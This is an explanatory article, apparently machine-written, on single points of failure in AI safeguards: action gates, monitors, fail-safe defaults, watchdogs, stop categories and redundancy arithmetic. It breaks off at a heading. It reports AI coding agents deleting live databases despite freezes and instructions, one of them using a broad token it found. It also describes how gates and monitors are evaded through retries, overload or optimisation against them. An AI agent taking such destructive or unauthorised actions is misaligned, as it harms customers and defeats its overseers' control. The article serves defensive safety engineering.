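# Single points of failure in AI safeguards: fail-safe design, redundancy, containment and reliability assessment

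## What AI safeguards are and how one fault can defeat them

An AI safeguard is a physical, software or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include the emergency stop on a robot arm, a filter that rejects certain requests, and a rule that an employee must approve a payment before it goes out. A single point of failure is one component, assumption or decision whose failure alone defeats the protection. Engineers have looked for such points in aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors for decades. Much of their method applies to AI, but not all of it, because an AI safeguard sometimes has to withstand a person or program that is searching for a way past it.

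Many of the cases that follow concern AI agents. An agent produces text, as a chatbot does, but it can also use tools to run commands, edit files and send instructions to other companies' services through an API, the interface through which one program controls another. When an agent guesses wrong, it can take a wrong action in a live system.

### One deletion and six safeguards

Suppose a software company asks an agent to fix a fault in its test environment, and the agent proposes to delete a database. The database is actually the live one, which holds every customer's records.

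The first safeguard is model training. The developer has trained the model to avoid destructive steps or to ask before taking them, so its next output may be a question to the user instead of a command. This is a form of prevention, but it is not guaranteed to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) found that developers still cannot fully prevent general-purpose AI systems from performing even well-known and overtly harmful actions.

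If the agent does issue the command, an action gate checks it first. The gate is a separate program that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it before it is executed. The database service then enforces the agent's permissions. It checks the credential sent with the command (typically a token, a long string that programs use as a password) and refuses the command if the credential does not cover deletions. A sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, also prevents harm by leaving the agent without a network path to the live database, so even an authorised command cannot reach it. It limits harm too, because any damage the agent does is confined to the sandbox.

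A monitor is a program that only detects problems. It reads the agent's actions, and sometimes the reasoning text that the model writes before acting, and alerts staff when something looks wrong. The person who receives the alert can stop the agent. Stopping it partway through the deletion limits the damage, but if company rules require that person's approval beforehand, they can prevent the deletion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two weaknesses of humans in this role. They decide slowly, and they are prone to automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated system without enough scrutiny.

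Backups and undo functions may sit behind all six, for use only once harm has begun. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats mitigation, isolation and recovery as separate functions alongside prevention and detection. Here, "limiting harm" usually covers all three.

Nearly everything in the example is software, apart from the human. Physical safeguards act on the machine or its surroundings: an emergency stop, a breaker that cuts power to a server rack, a network cable that someone unplugs, or an interlock, such as a switch that cuts a robot's power when its cage door opens. Organisational safeguards are rules and duties, such as approval procedures, on-call rotas and bans on changes during a sensitive week.

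An organisational rule is easily mistaken for a software barrier. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit under a declared "code and action freeze". Fortune (2025) reported his account that the agent still deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently an instruction that nothing between the agent and the database enforced.

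### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had an incident very similar to the running example. It was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's production (live) database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

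None of the six safeguards stopped the agent. Training and written instructions did not hold. The founder, Jer Crane, published a text in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, but a model's account of its own conduct is poor evidence of why it acted. Crane's diagnosis, in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, is more useful: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". (A system prompt is the standing instruction that an operator gives a model.) No gate required confirmation. The permissions check worked as designed and allowed the command, because the agent had found a token on the developer's machine with the broadest of Railway's four levels of access. Abdelwahab explains this from the provider's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Whatever isolation the agent had did not keep it from the token or the provider's API. Nine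 seconds was too short for a monitor to alert a person and for that person to act.

One more protection ought to have applied. Deletions through Railway's dashboard stayed reversible for 48 hours. Deletions through the API took effect at once.

The data survived because Railway keeps off-site disaster backups even for customers who haven't configured any. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and early coverage described a partial restoration with serious gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* later reported that the data had been recovered, apparently in full. Within a week of the deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the 48-hour undo window for API deletions too.

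The token was a single point of failure for the outage, because nothing else could prevent it once the agent used the token. It was not one for permanent data loss, which would also have required the off-site copy to fail. Whether something counts as a single point of failure depends on the harm in question, so an analysis that leaves the harm vague will get this wrong.

Fixes in such cases are mostly made outside the agent. After a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of the course platform DataTalks.Club, the user, Grigorev, did not change the agent, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. He added backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection in the infrastructure.

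### Demands and latent failures

Engineers call an occasion that calls for a safeguard a demand. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the safeguard does not work on such an occasion. Suppose the agent proposes 20 wrong deletions a year and the gate misses one in 100, with nothing behind it. Then

harmful deletions per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2,

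or about one every five years. If the company runs ten times as many agents, it can expect two a year from exactly the same gate. A safeguard can become inadequate without getting any worse.

The probability also applies to only one kind of demand, since a backup that works very well against one kind of deletion can be useless against another. A Railway customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a database asked for the same rescue that PocketOS got. The reply in the support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the two scenarios were very different. According to the reply, PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume, an infrastructure-level event that the provider's snapshots exist to cover.

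A latent failure, such as a dead smoke alarm, stays unnoticed until a demand or a test reveals it. The lack of an undo window for API deletions was latent for many of Railway's customers, though the API documentation described the deletion as permanent. One customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and learned from a Railway employee in the thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour undo window covered only deletions through the dashboard. A trial deletion of an empty volume through the API would have revealed this without any loss of data.

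### Single points that are not components

A single point of failure is often something outside the safeguards that would not appear on a diagram of them, like the token at PocketOS. In the running example, the gate and the monitor may both rely on a model from one supplier, so an outage there would disable both. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) puts market concentration and single points of failure under one heading among the systemic risks of AI. The gate and the monitor may also share a power feed with the alarm console. *Looking Forward* (2025) sorts the ways an agent system can fail into eleven layers, with power and hardware near the bottom and the agents at the top, and describes failures that spread both up and down.

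A working monitor and an attentive employee are no help if every alert between them goes through one chat channel that somebody has muted. A single administrator may also have the authority to switch the gate off, and may do so when busy.

Shared assumptions are harder to spot. The belief that nothing in the test environment can touch production may explain why the token is broad, the sandbox is loose and the human approves requests after a glance. If that belief is false, all three safeguards weaken together. Recovery can have the same flaw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. PocketOS looked like an example until the off-site copy turned up, because one API call had removed both the database and the visible backups.

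*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that when training is a model's only protection, training is a single point of failure that known attacks can often overcome. The paper proposes surrounding the model with input filters, tool gates, output screening, sandboxes, monitoring and human approval.

### Redundancy, diversity and defence in depth

Redundancy protects a function by giving it more channels than it needs, so that it still works if one fails. For example, two copies of the gate might run on two servers. Diversity is redundancy whose channels differ in design. One gate might check commands against a fixed list while another uses an AI model to judge them, in the hope that they will not make the same mistake. Defence in depth means several successive safeguards, each of which should hold if the others fail. The six safeguards in the running example form a defence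 in depth, at least in theory.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that such layers complement each other and that one cannot replace another, since each covers a different failure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a minimum set of defences for agents in production, including tool sandboxes, action logs and mandatory human review of irreversible actions. But the survey found no published defences for seven of the 28 combinations of system layer and attack time-scale.

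The attraction of depth is arithmetical. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 against ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail at once, the chance of harm is

0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten factors) = 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001.

Ten mediocre layers are a hundred million times less likely to all fail than one good layer is to fail, but only if the ten fail independently. Suppose that on one demand in 1,000, a stolen or over-broad credential gets an action past all ten layers. The chance of harm is then at least 0.001, ten million times the figure calculated by assuming independence. Adding an eleventh layer that the same credential bypasses would not lower that minimum.

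Common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail from one shared cause. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* claims that each of its layers "operates independently", but this needs evidence for each particular system, because layers drawn as separate boxes can still share a cause of failure. *Towards Safe World Models* is more careful. It describes defence in depth as "not simple duplication" and calls for layers with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat them all.

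### Reliability and safety

A part is reliable if it consistently meets its specification under the conditions for which it was designed. A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm. People tend to use the words interchangeably, but that would hide the problem in the PocketOS case, where customers lost their bookings even though Railway's API was reliable. The API received a valid token and a valid command, and it carried out the command as documented.

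A part can also be unreliable but safe. A gate that crashes every week and blocks all actions until someone restarts it is unreliable, but its crashes don't cause any databases to be deleted. Fail-safe systems are deliberately designed to fail this way. An unsafe system can therefore pass a test of whether each part meets its specification, so someone also has to check whether the specifications together prevent the harm.

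### Three kinds of failure

Random hardware faults, such as a stuck relay or a failed disk, come from wear, heat and variation in manufacture. Two disks seldom fail in the same hour unless they share a cause of failure, so adding a second disk helps a great deal. A count of past failures also gives a usable estimate of future ones.

Systematic design faults are mistakes in a specification, a program or a configuration. Software does not wear out, but a bug is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever its triggering condition arises. The missing undo window affected every deletion through the API, and a second identical server would have failed in the same way. The probability of failure therefore depends mostly on how often the triggering condition arises.

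Deliberate or goal-directed pressure concentrates demands where a safeguard is weakest, so they are no longer a random sample of what it might face. An attacker may craft inputs to get past a filter. An agent may also try to get around a safeguard that blocks its task, even when no one intends harm. At PocketOS, when one credential did not work, an agent used another that did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deployment-time monitors and controls as often effective against unintentional harm but imperfect, "especially under malicious attacks optimised to make them fail". It adds that a monitor can become unreliable when developers optimise a system against the monitor's scores.

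An agent can get past a safeguard just by trying repeatedly. Suppose an agent tries 100 different commands toward the same end, and the gate misses one command in 100. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. If the gate locks the agent out after its third refusal, an agent that doesn't learn from refusals has only about a 3 per cent chance of success, even though the gate is no better at judging a single command.

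## What a safeguard should do when it breaks

Any safeguard can break, and its designer can often choose what happens when it does. The standard example is George Westinghouse's railway brake. In his first design, patented in 1869, a pump on the locomotive sent compressed air along the train to press the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the train had no brakes.

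His improved 1872 design reversed the role of the pressure. Each car carries its own tank of compressed air, and a valve compares the pressure in the tank with that in a pipe running the length of the train. Full pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off and refills the tank. When the pipe pressure drops, the valve sends air from the tank to the brake. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose or a parted coupling also lets air out, so either fault applies the brakes.

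Engineers therefore conclude that the safe state should need no power, signal or decision, while the dangerous state should need a continuous supply of whatever sustains it. A device designed this way is fail-safe.

Westinghouse's brake follows this rule only in part, because the brakes still need air in the tanks. Repeated braking on a long descent can empty the tanks faster than the pipe refills them. Emergency braking also depends on a rapid fall in pressure, so a slow leak does not trigger it. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, air leaked slowly from the brakes of a parked oil train after firefighters had shut down its locomotive. The hand brakes could not hold the train, which rolled into the town and killed 47 people. The parking brake on a heavy lorry follows the rule more closely. A spring applies the brake and compressed air holds the spring back, so the brake goes on when the air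 runs out. A system can be fail-safe for some failures and not others, so anyone who calls it fail-safe has to list the failures they mean.

### Circuits, timers and stop buttons

The electrical version is called de-energise-to-trip. A robot's motor can be powered through a relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. If the magnet's current runs through the stop button, the cage-door switch and a temperature sensor in series, the motor gets power only while all three conduct. Pressing the button stops the motor, and so does a broken wire or a power cut. Some British trains have a wire that loops around the whole train and must carry current to keep the brakes off, so if the train splits, both halves brake.

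The relay can still fail dangerously if its contacts weld together, because the motor then keeps running even when the magnet loses power. De-energise-to-trip is the wrong choice for some safeguards. A gas system that smothers fires in a server room can also suffocate the people in it, so it should not discharge at every power cut. Such systems usually need power to act, so they need a backup battery and regular wiring checks.

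Interlocks such as the cage-door switch work best as hardware that the control software cannot override. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, replaced hardware interlocks from earlier models with software, leading to patients' deaths.

Unlike a door switch, a watchdog timer detects a control program that has frozen with its last command still in force. The timer counts down, and the program must keep resetting it. If the timer reaches zero, it cuts the power or restarts the program. The interval matters because an arm moving at one metre per second can travel 20 centimetres before a 200-millisecond watchdog trips. The reset should also depend on the main program doing useful work, because a separate background routine may keep resetting the timer long after the main program has frozen.

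A heartbeat is a similar signal between machines. Suppose the monitor in the running example sends one every five seconds, and the database service cuts off the agent after three missed beats. The agent could then act for up to 15 seconds without a working monitor, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. Permission to act should lapse when the monitor's heartbeat stops, because a heartbeat from the agent shows only that the agent is running. A credential that expires every few minutes unless the monitor renews it has the same effect, but the agent could then act without a working monitor until the credential expires.

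The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the standard, gives a rough analogy for an AI agent.

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Kill the process and revoke its credentials |
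| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | Finish or undo the current step, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | Pause the process and leave its credentials valid |

An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which stops the machine under power and then cuts it. The choice depends on the machine, since cutting power to a vertical axis may let its load fall, and a heavy saw blade can spin for longer without powered braking. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine, because somebody may still have a hand in it. A paused AI agent calls for the same caution, because if its credentials still work, any fault that restarts it also restores all its access.

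### When the gate does not answer

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the rule into computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under the name "fail-safe defaults". They advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. If a system lists what it permits and someone forgets an entry, a legitimate user is refused and complains, which exposes the mistake. If it lists what it forbids, a forgotten entry is a latent failure, because it lets somebody in and perhaps nobody notices.

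The designer of an action gate must choose what happens when a command matches no rule and what happens when the gate crashes, returns an error or takes too long to reply. In either case, a fail-closed gate blocks the action and a fail-open gate lets it through.

Take the agent from the running example, which proposes 20 wrong deletions a year to a gate that misses one in 100. Suppose it proposes 200,000 actions a year altogether, and the gate times out on one in 200, regardless of what the action is. The expected number of harmful deletions per year is then

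fail-closed: 20 × 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 0.2

fail-open: 20 × (0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 0.3.

Failing closed prevents one harmful deletion every ten years, but it also blocks about 1,000 actions a year, nearly all of them harmless. If each block takes five minutes of an employee's time, the company loses about 83 hours a year, or 830 hours per deletion prevented. That is probably worthwhile for a live customer database but not for a scratch copy that anyone can rebuild. Automatic retries would reduce the lost time, since many timeouts clear on the second attempt.

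Assuming that timeouts happen at random can understate the risk of a fail-open gate. A gate may be slowest on long, complicated commands or when an agent is issuing commands very quickly, and it may also be most needed then. If it times out on one wrong deletion in ten, the fail-open figure rises to 20 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1), or about 2.2 a year, while the fail-closed figure stays just under 0.2. An attacker can cause even more timeouts by overloading the gate on purpose, which lets commands reach the database unchecked if the gate fails open. If it fails closed, the overload only stops work, although a long stoppage can be harmful too.

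A crashed fail-open gate is also easy to overlook, because everyone's work continues. If nobody notices for 30 days, about 1.6 wrong deletions will pass unchecked.

But a safeguard that fails closed can also block the commands needed during an outage, such as one that restores a backup or shuts down a runaway job. A sensible compromise is to set the default for each kind of action, with deletions failing closed and harmless status checks failing open, and to give staff a separate, logged route for emergency repairs. Reading data isn't automatically harmless, because an agent that reads customer records may then send them somewhere.

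These settings do little if the agent can bypass the gate. An agent that holds the database credential and only asks the gate for approval can still delete data after the gate crashes. The software equivalent of the relay is a setup where only the gate holds the credential and the agent cannot find another, so a crash leaves the agent unable to delete anything.

### Handing control to something simpler

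Some systems can't simply stop when a component fails. An aircraft whose autopilot fails still has to fly. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, handles this with two controllers and a monitor that switches between them. A complex controller, which may be too complicated to verify fully, runs the system in normal conditions. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. The monitor tracks the system's state and hands over to the simple controller before the system reaches a point from which that controller could not recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose flight controls had a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

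Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems with complex functions, describes a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around the complex part. The approach is attractive for AI because nobody has to prove that a neural network is always right, provided the other components catch every dangerous error.

Much depends on when the switch acts. Consider a warehouse cart under a learned controller, with a simple brake as the fallback. At speed v, with a reaction delay t and a braking deceleration a, the cart needs a distance of

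d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, d is 0.7 metres. The monitor must therefore trigger the brake at least 0.7 metres from a wall. Now suppose the speed sensor reads half the true speed. The monitor calculates a stopping distance of about 0.23 metres and waits. The cart hits the wall at 1.95 metres per second, almost full speed, although the brake works perfectly.

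The switching logic can thus become the new single point of failure. It transfers control from a controller that isn't fully trusted to a trusted fallback, and a wrong reading makes that fallback useless. If the learned controller and the monitor rely on the same speed sensor, one fault can both cause the dangerous approach and hide it. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor and the switch as strictly as the fallback, and give them their own sensors where they can. A switch that acts too readily is also a problem, because staff who lose hours to false handovers may disable it.

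The idea is even harder to apply to software agents. A monitor can track the distance between a cart and a wall as the cart approaches, but an agent can delete a healthy database with a single command. A monitor that checks only the current state would detect nothing wrong until recovery was impossible. It has to check each proposed action and its predicted result, which is much harder to work out than a stopping distance.

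### The Cruise pull-over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and a front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7.7 miles per hour (12 kilometres per hour), according to an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). The woman survived with severe injuries.

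The pull-over was itself a safety function. After certain faults or collisions, Cruise's software was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state. It could either make an emergency stop, which was simpler, or move to the edge of the outermost lane and stop there. Exponent concluded that the collision-detection system had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact, and that this error led the software to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

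A second error, a mislabelled lane edge in the taxi's map, also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for a pull-over, but the map error led the software to reject the spot. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was. The software's collision response was cautious in treating every object that was not a vehicle as a person, but it got the person's location wrong.

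A simpler safeguard ended the dragging. Cruise sorted malfunctions into five degraded states, with simpler responses as the car became less able to drive. In the second state the car could still return to base, in the third it pulled over, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. The trapped woman's body made a wheel slip. The mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after impact, and it came to rest three seconds later. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. He adds that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure as the source of the accident. A fallback triggered only by component faults would have had nothing to react to until the wheel slipped.

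Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that the car should have waited for remote staff, even though a stationary car in a traffic lane at night can cause another collision or block an ambulance. The car had requested their help but did not wait for a reply. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, so waiting a few more seconds would have given a person the chance to look before it moved. Cruise had already faced complaints about obstructed roads, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design, though the investigation gave no such reason.

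Koopman's argument is convincing for this case. A stopped car can still pull over a minute later, but nobody can undo the dragging. When it isn't clear which state is safest, the better default is usually the one that leaves the most options open, unless waiting is doing serious harm. Any default can only help so much, though, because, as Koopman also observes, a "minimal risk condition" is only a label for a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

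### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

An agent working on live data can be in a similar position. Suppose the software company asks its agent to move customer records to a new database. The agent copies the records, redirects the booking system and then deletes the originals. A category 0 stop during the copying does little harm, because the originals are intact. But if the stop comes when the agent has disconnected the booking system from the old database and not yet connected it to the new one, the company goes offline.

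If the move takes an hour and the booking system is disconnected for six minutes of it, stopping the agent at a random moment has a 10 per cent chance of causing an outage. If the agent prepares everything first and then switches over in one second, the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent. Designing the task this way makes the stop safer without changing how the stop works. Database transactions already do part of this by grouping several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. However, a transaction can't recall an email or reverse a payment that another company has processed.

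For those steps, a category 1 stop may be better, with a fixed script that finishes or reverses the current step before the credentials expire. The script should be simple enough to test, and it should not rely on the agent's cooperation, because asking a misbehaving agent to clean up prolongs its access. If the agent is deleting records, or someone has taken control of it, it is better to cut its access immediately, even if the repair is messy.

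Tests and training runs are usually easier to stop than live services, because few outsiders depend on them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that a model might have reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a standing rule for pausing work after a security alarm. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each token, a small unit of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely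 violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity".

Under a fail-safe rule, staff can stop the model if they doubt it is safe, without having to show that it is doing something dangerous. This is better than a rule that lets work continue until someone proves harm, especially when the people on call know that a pause will delay an expensive training run.

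The mechanism is less fail-safe than the policy, though, because a person still has to act. If the page goes to a silent phone, or the teams are still arguing when the half-hour ends, the activity continues. In the relay's terms, stopping requires a signal. A timer could reverse this by pausing the run after 30 minutes unless someone had cleared the alarm. If staff failed to respond to five alarms in 100, the timer would pause five runs that the published rule would let continue. It would also cause some needless pauses, which seem tolerable for training runs that can resume from a saved state.

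The delay is also long by the standards of software. OpenAI has a separate target to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. That may be soon enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but not to stop a nine-second deletion. A gate has to check fast, irreversible actions before they run.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a more capable model, it extended the requirement to all use with tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. OpenAI does not explain in the post what happens to a run if the monitoring stops. If the run continues, the arrangement fails open, even if the rule for alarms is strict.

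### Stops for machines that AI operates

Agents are also beginning to operate physical equipment, where the older kinds of stop apply directly. Anthropic has opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets AI agents control devices such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid handlers. A driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device, gives each machine simple commands for reading and setting values, and produces a reference file listing what the agent can measure and adjust and which safety limits will be enforced. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limits on a heavy robot arm's speed and angles.

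Such limits are useful because they keep the energy of a mistake low before anyone has to stop it. Whether they are safeguards depends on what enforces them. A limit that the agent only reads is advice, like the instructions at PocketOS. A limit in the driver is stronger but can be affected by the driver's bugs, while one in the motor controller still holds when the driver fails.

The preview also makes watchdogs more important. An agent can chain commands into a script that runs without further reasoning at each step, which helps when a device must respond faster than the model can. But the script could keep running after the agent has crashed or lost its connection, unless a watchdog stops the device when the agent's heartbeat signal is missing. Anthropic's announcement describes no emergency-stop function, and it acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.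 At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that errors from foaming samples were a physical problem, not a software bug. Laboratories that use the standard should therefore keep a hardwired stop that works without the agent, the driver or the network.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers AI-based safety functions for the first time. The Next Web argues that a file restricting an arm's speed performs a safety function, and that for high-risk categories a manufacturer's own declaration of conformity will no longer be enough. But a regulator might look at the component that enforces the limit rather than the file.

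Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, which is close to a category 0 stop for a whole room. It protects people from fire and electric shock, but using it to stop an AI agent would also shut down every unrelated service in the room. It cannot recall a command the agent has already sent to another company, or stop a copy of the agent in another building. Revoking the agent's credentials is more selective, but works only if staff know which credentials it has. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), US lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Such a law would have to specify what the switch cuts off and what happens if nobody is there to press it.

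## Redundant channels and the failures they share

If a relay's contacts weld shut, a robot's motor can keep running after somebody presses the stop button. Designers usually add a second relay in series, so that either one can cut the power. Each relay and its wiring form a channel, a set of parts that can do the protective job alone. How much the second channel helps depends on how the designer combines the two and on what they have in common.

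### Counting votes

Engineers name an arrangement by how many of its channels are needed to trigger the safe action. Two relays in series are 1-out-of-2 because either can stop the motor, while two in parallel are 2-out-of-2 because the motor runs until both open. In a 2-out-of-3 arrangement, any two of the three channels can trigger the safe action.

If two managers must both approve a payment, the rule is 1-out-of-2, because the safe action is to refuse and either manager can refuse. Two action gates are also 1-out-of-2 when a command runs only if both allow it. These rules are easy to misread as 2-out-of-2 because the name counts the channels needed to trigger the safe action, not the approvals needed to proceed.

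Suppose each channel develops unnoticed dangerous failures at a constant rate of L per year, and staff test all the channels every T years and repair any failures they find. For example, an action gate might approve everything because its login has expired. If Lt is small, the probability that a channel has failed by time t after a test is about Lt. This probability rises from zero to LT before the next test, so its average is LT/2.

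A 1-out-of-2 pair fails only if both channels have failed, which has a probability of (Lt)². This averages (LT)²/3 over the interval. A 2-out-of-2 pair fails if either channel has failed, so its average is twice LT/2, or LT. A 2-out-of-3 group fails once any two channels have failed. There are three such pairs, each contributing (LT)²/3, so the total is (LT)².

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, derives these approximations for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) with reliability block diagrams (RBD). It assumes that the channels are identical and independent and that repairs take negligible time. Their *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* illustrates where the divisors come from. A single channel that fails at a random moment is dead for half the interval on average. If both channels in a pair fail, the pair is dead only after the second failure, which on average leaves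 the last third of the interval.

The table uses L = 0.02 a year and T = 1 year. The last column is for the earlier example of an agent that proposes 200,000 actions a year, nearly all harmless, assuming that each gate wrongly blocks one harmless action in 200, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | With L = 0.02, T = 1 | Harmless actions blocked per year |
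|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | LT/2 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 1-out-of-2 | (LT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 1,995 |
| 2-out-of-2 | LT | 0.02 | 5 |
| 2-out-of-3 | (LT)² | 0.0004 | 15 |

A 1-out-of-2 pair misses the fewest demands but nearly doubles the false trips. A 2-out-of-2 pair almost eliminates false trips but misses twice as many demands as one gate. It can still be the right choice when the protective action is dangerous, as with the gas system that can suffocate people in a server room. A 2-out-of-3 group keeps both missed demands and false trips low, which is why it is common in industrial plants despite the cost of a third channel.

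False trips can be expensive because they stop production. In NTNU's *Exercises 11*, a problem set for engineering students, each channel trips falsely about once in 10,000 hours and takes 24 hours to repair. One channel would stop production for about 21 hours a year, and a 1-out-of-2 pair would stop it for about 42.

Repairs can also reduce protection more than the failures themselves do. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a 1-out-of-2 pair with annual tests in which each channel fails about once in 114 years. Unnoticed failures give the pair a probability of failure on demand of about 0.000026. If staff disconnect both channels for a month whenever one needs repair, and the plant keeps running, the repairs add about 0.0015 to that probability, 57 times as much as the unnoticed failures. Stopping the plant during the repair avoids this increase. A company that has to take both of its gates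 offline for an update should likewise pause the agent first.

### Three copies and a voter

Channels can also vote on the result of a calculation. In triple modular redundancy, three identical modules do the same work and a voter passes on the majority answer. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed it for computers that cannot be repaired during use, such as those in spacecraft. They credit the original concept to John von Neumann.

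Let R be the probability that one module works for the whole mission. The system works if all three modules work, with probability R³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3R²(1 − R). If the voter is perfect and the modules fail independently, the total is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

If each module has a reliability of R = 0.9, a majority vote of three modules has a reliability of 0.972, so the chance of failure falls from 10 per cent to under 3. If R = 0.4, the system's reliability is only 0.352, which is worse than one module's. The system's reliability minus that of one module is R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is negative when R is below 0.5, meaning each module is more likely to fail than to work.

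Even good modules reach that point if they run long enough without repair. UHCL's *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of course notes, shows that when modules fail at a constant rate, the triple system's mean time to failure is five-sixths of a single module's. If one module lasts 1,000 hours on average, the triple system lasts about 833. Yet over a 100-hour mission, the triple system has a 2.5 per cent chance of failing, against 9.5 per cent for one module. Average lifetime is therefore a poor guide to whether redundancy will help on a short mission.

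A voter is a single point of failure if there is only one. Three modules, each with R = 0.99, and a perfect voter fail about three times in 10,000 missions. If the voter itself fails once in 1,000 missions, the total rises to about 13 in 10,000, and the voter causes most of those failures. If the voter is only as reliable as a module, the arrangement is slightly less reliable than a single module.

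Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore split the computer into many small modules and triplicated the voters as well. Each voter feeds only one copy of the next module, so the next set of voters can outvote an error from a bad voter just as it would one from a bad module. Their example is a computer that has to run for as long as its own mean time to failure, which an ordinary machine would do only 37 per cent of the time. With voters of 0.999 reliability, 67 triplicated modules would raise this to 95 per cent, using 3.2 times the equipment. The best possible result, 98.8 per cent, would take 1,000 modules and six times the equipment. Beyond that, failures in the extra voters would outweigh the benefit of smaller modules.

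The outputs of redundant channels still have to be combined into a single action. With three action gates, a small script might collect the verdicts and forward the command, and anyone who can edit that script can defeat all three gates. It would be better for the database service to require signed approvals from two of the gates before it deletes anything. The service is still a single point of failure, but it already was one because it has to check credentials.

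### The single-failure criterion

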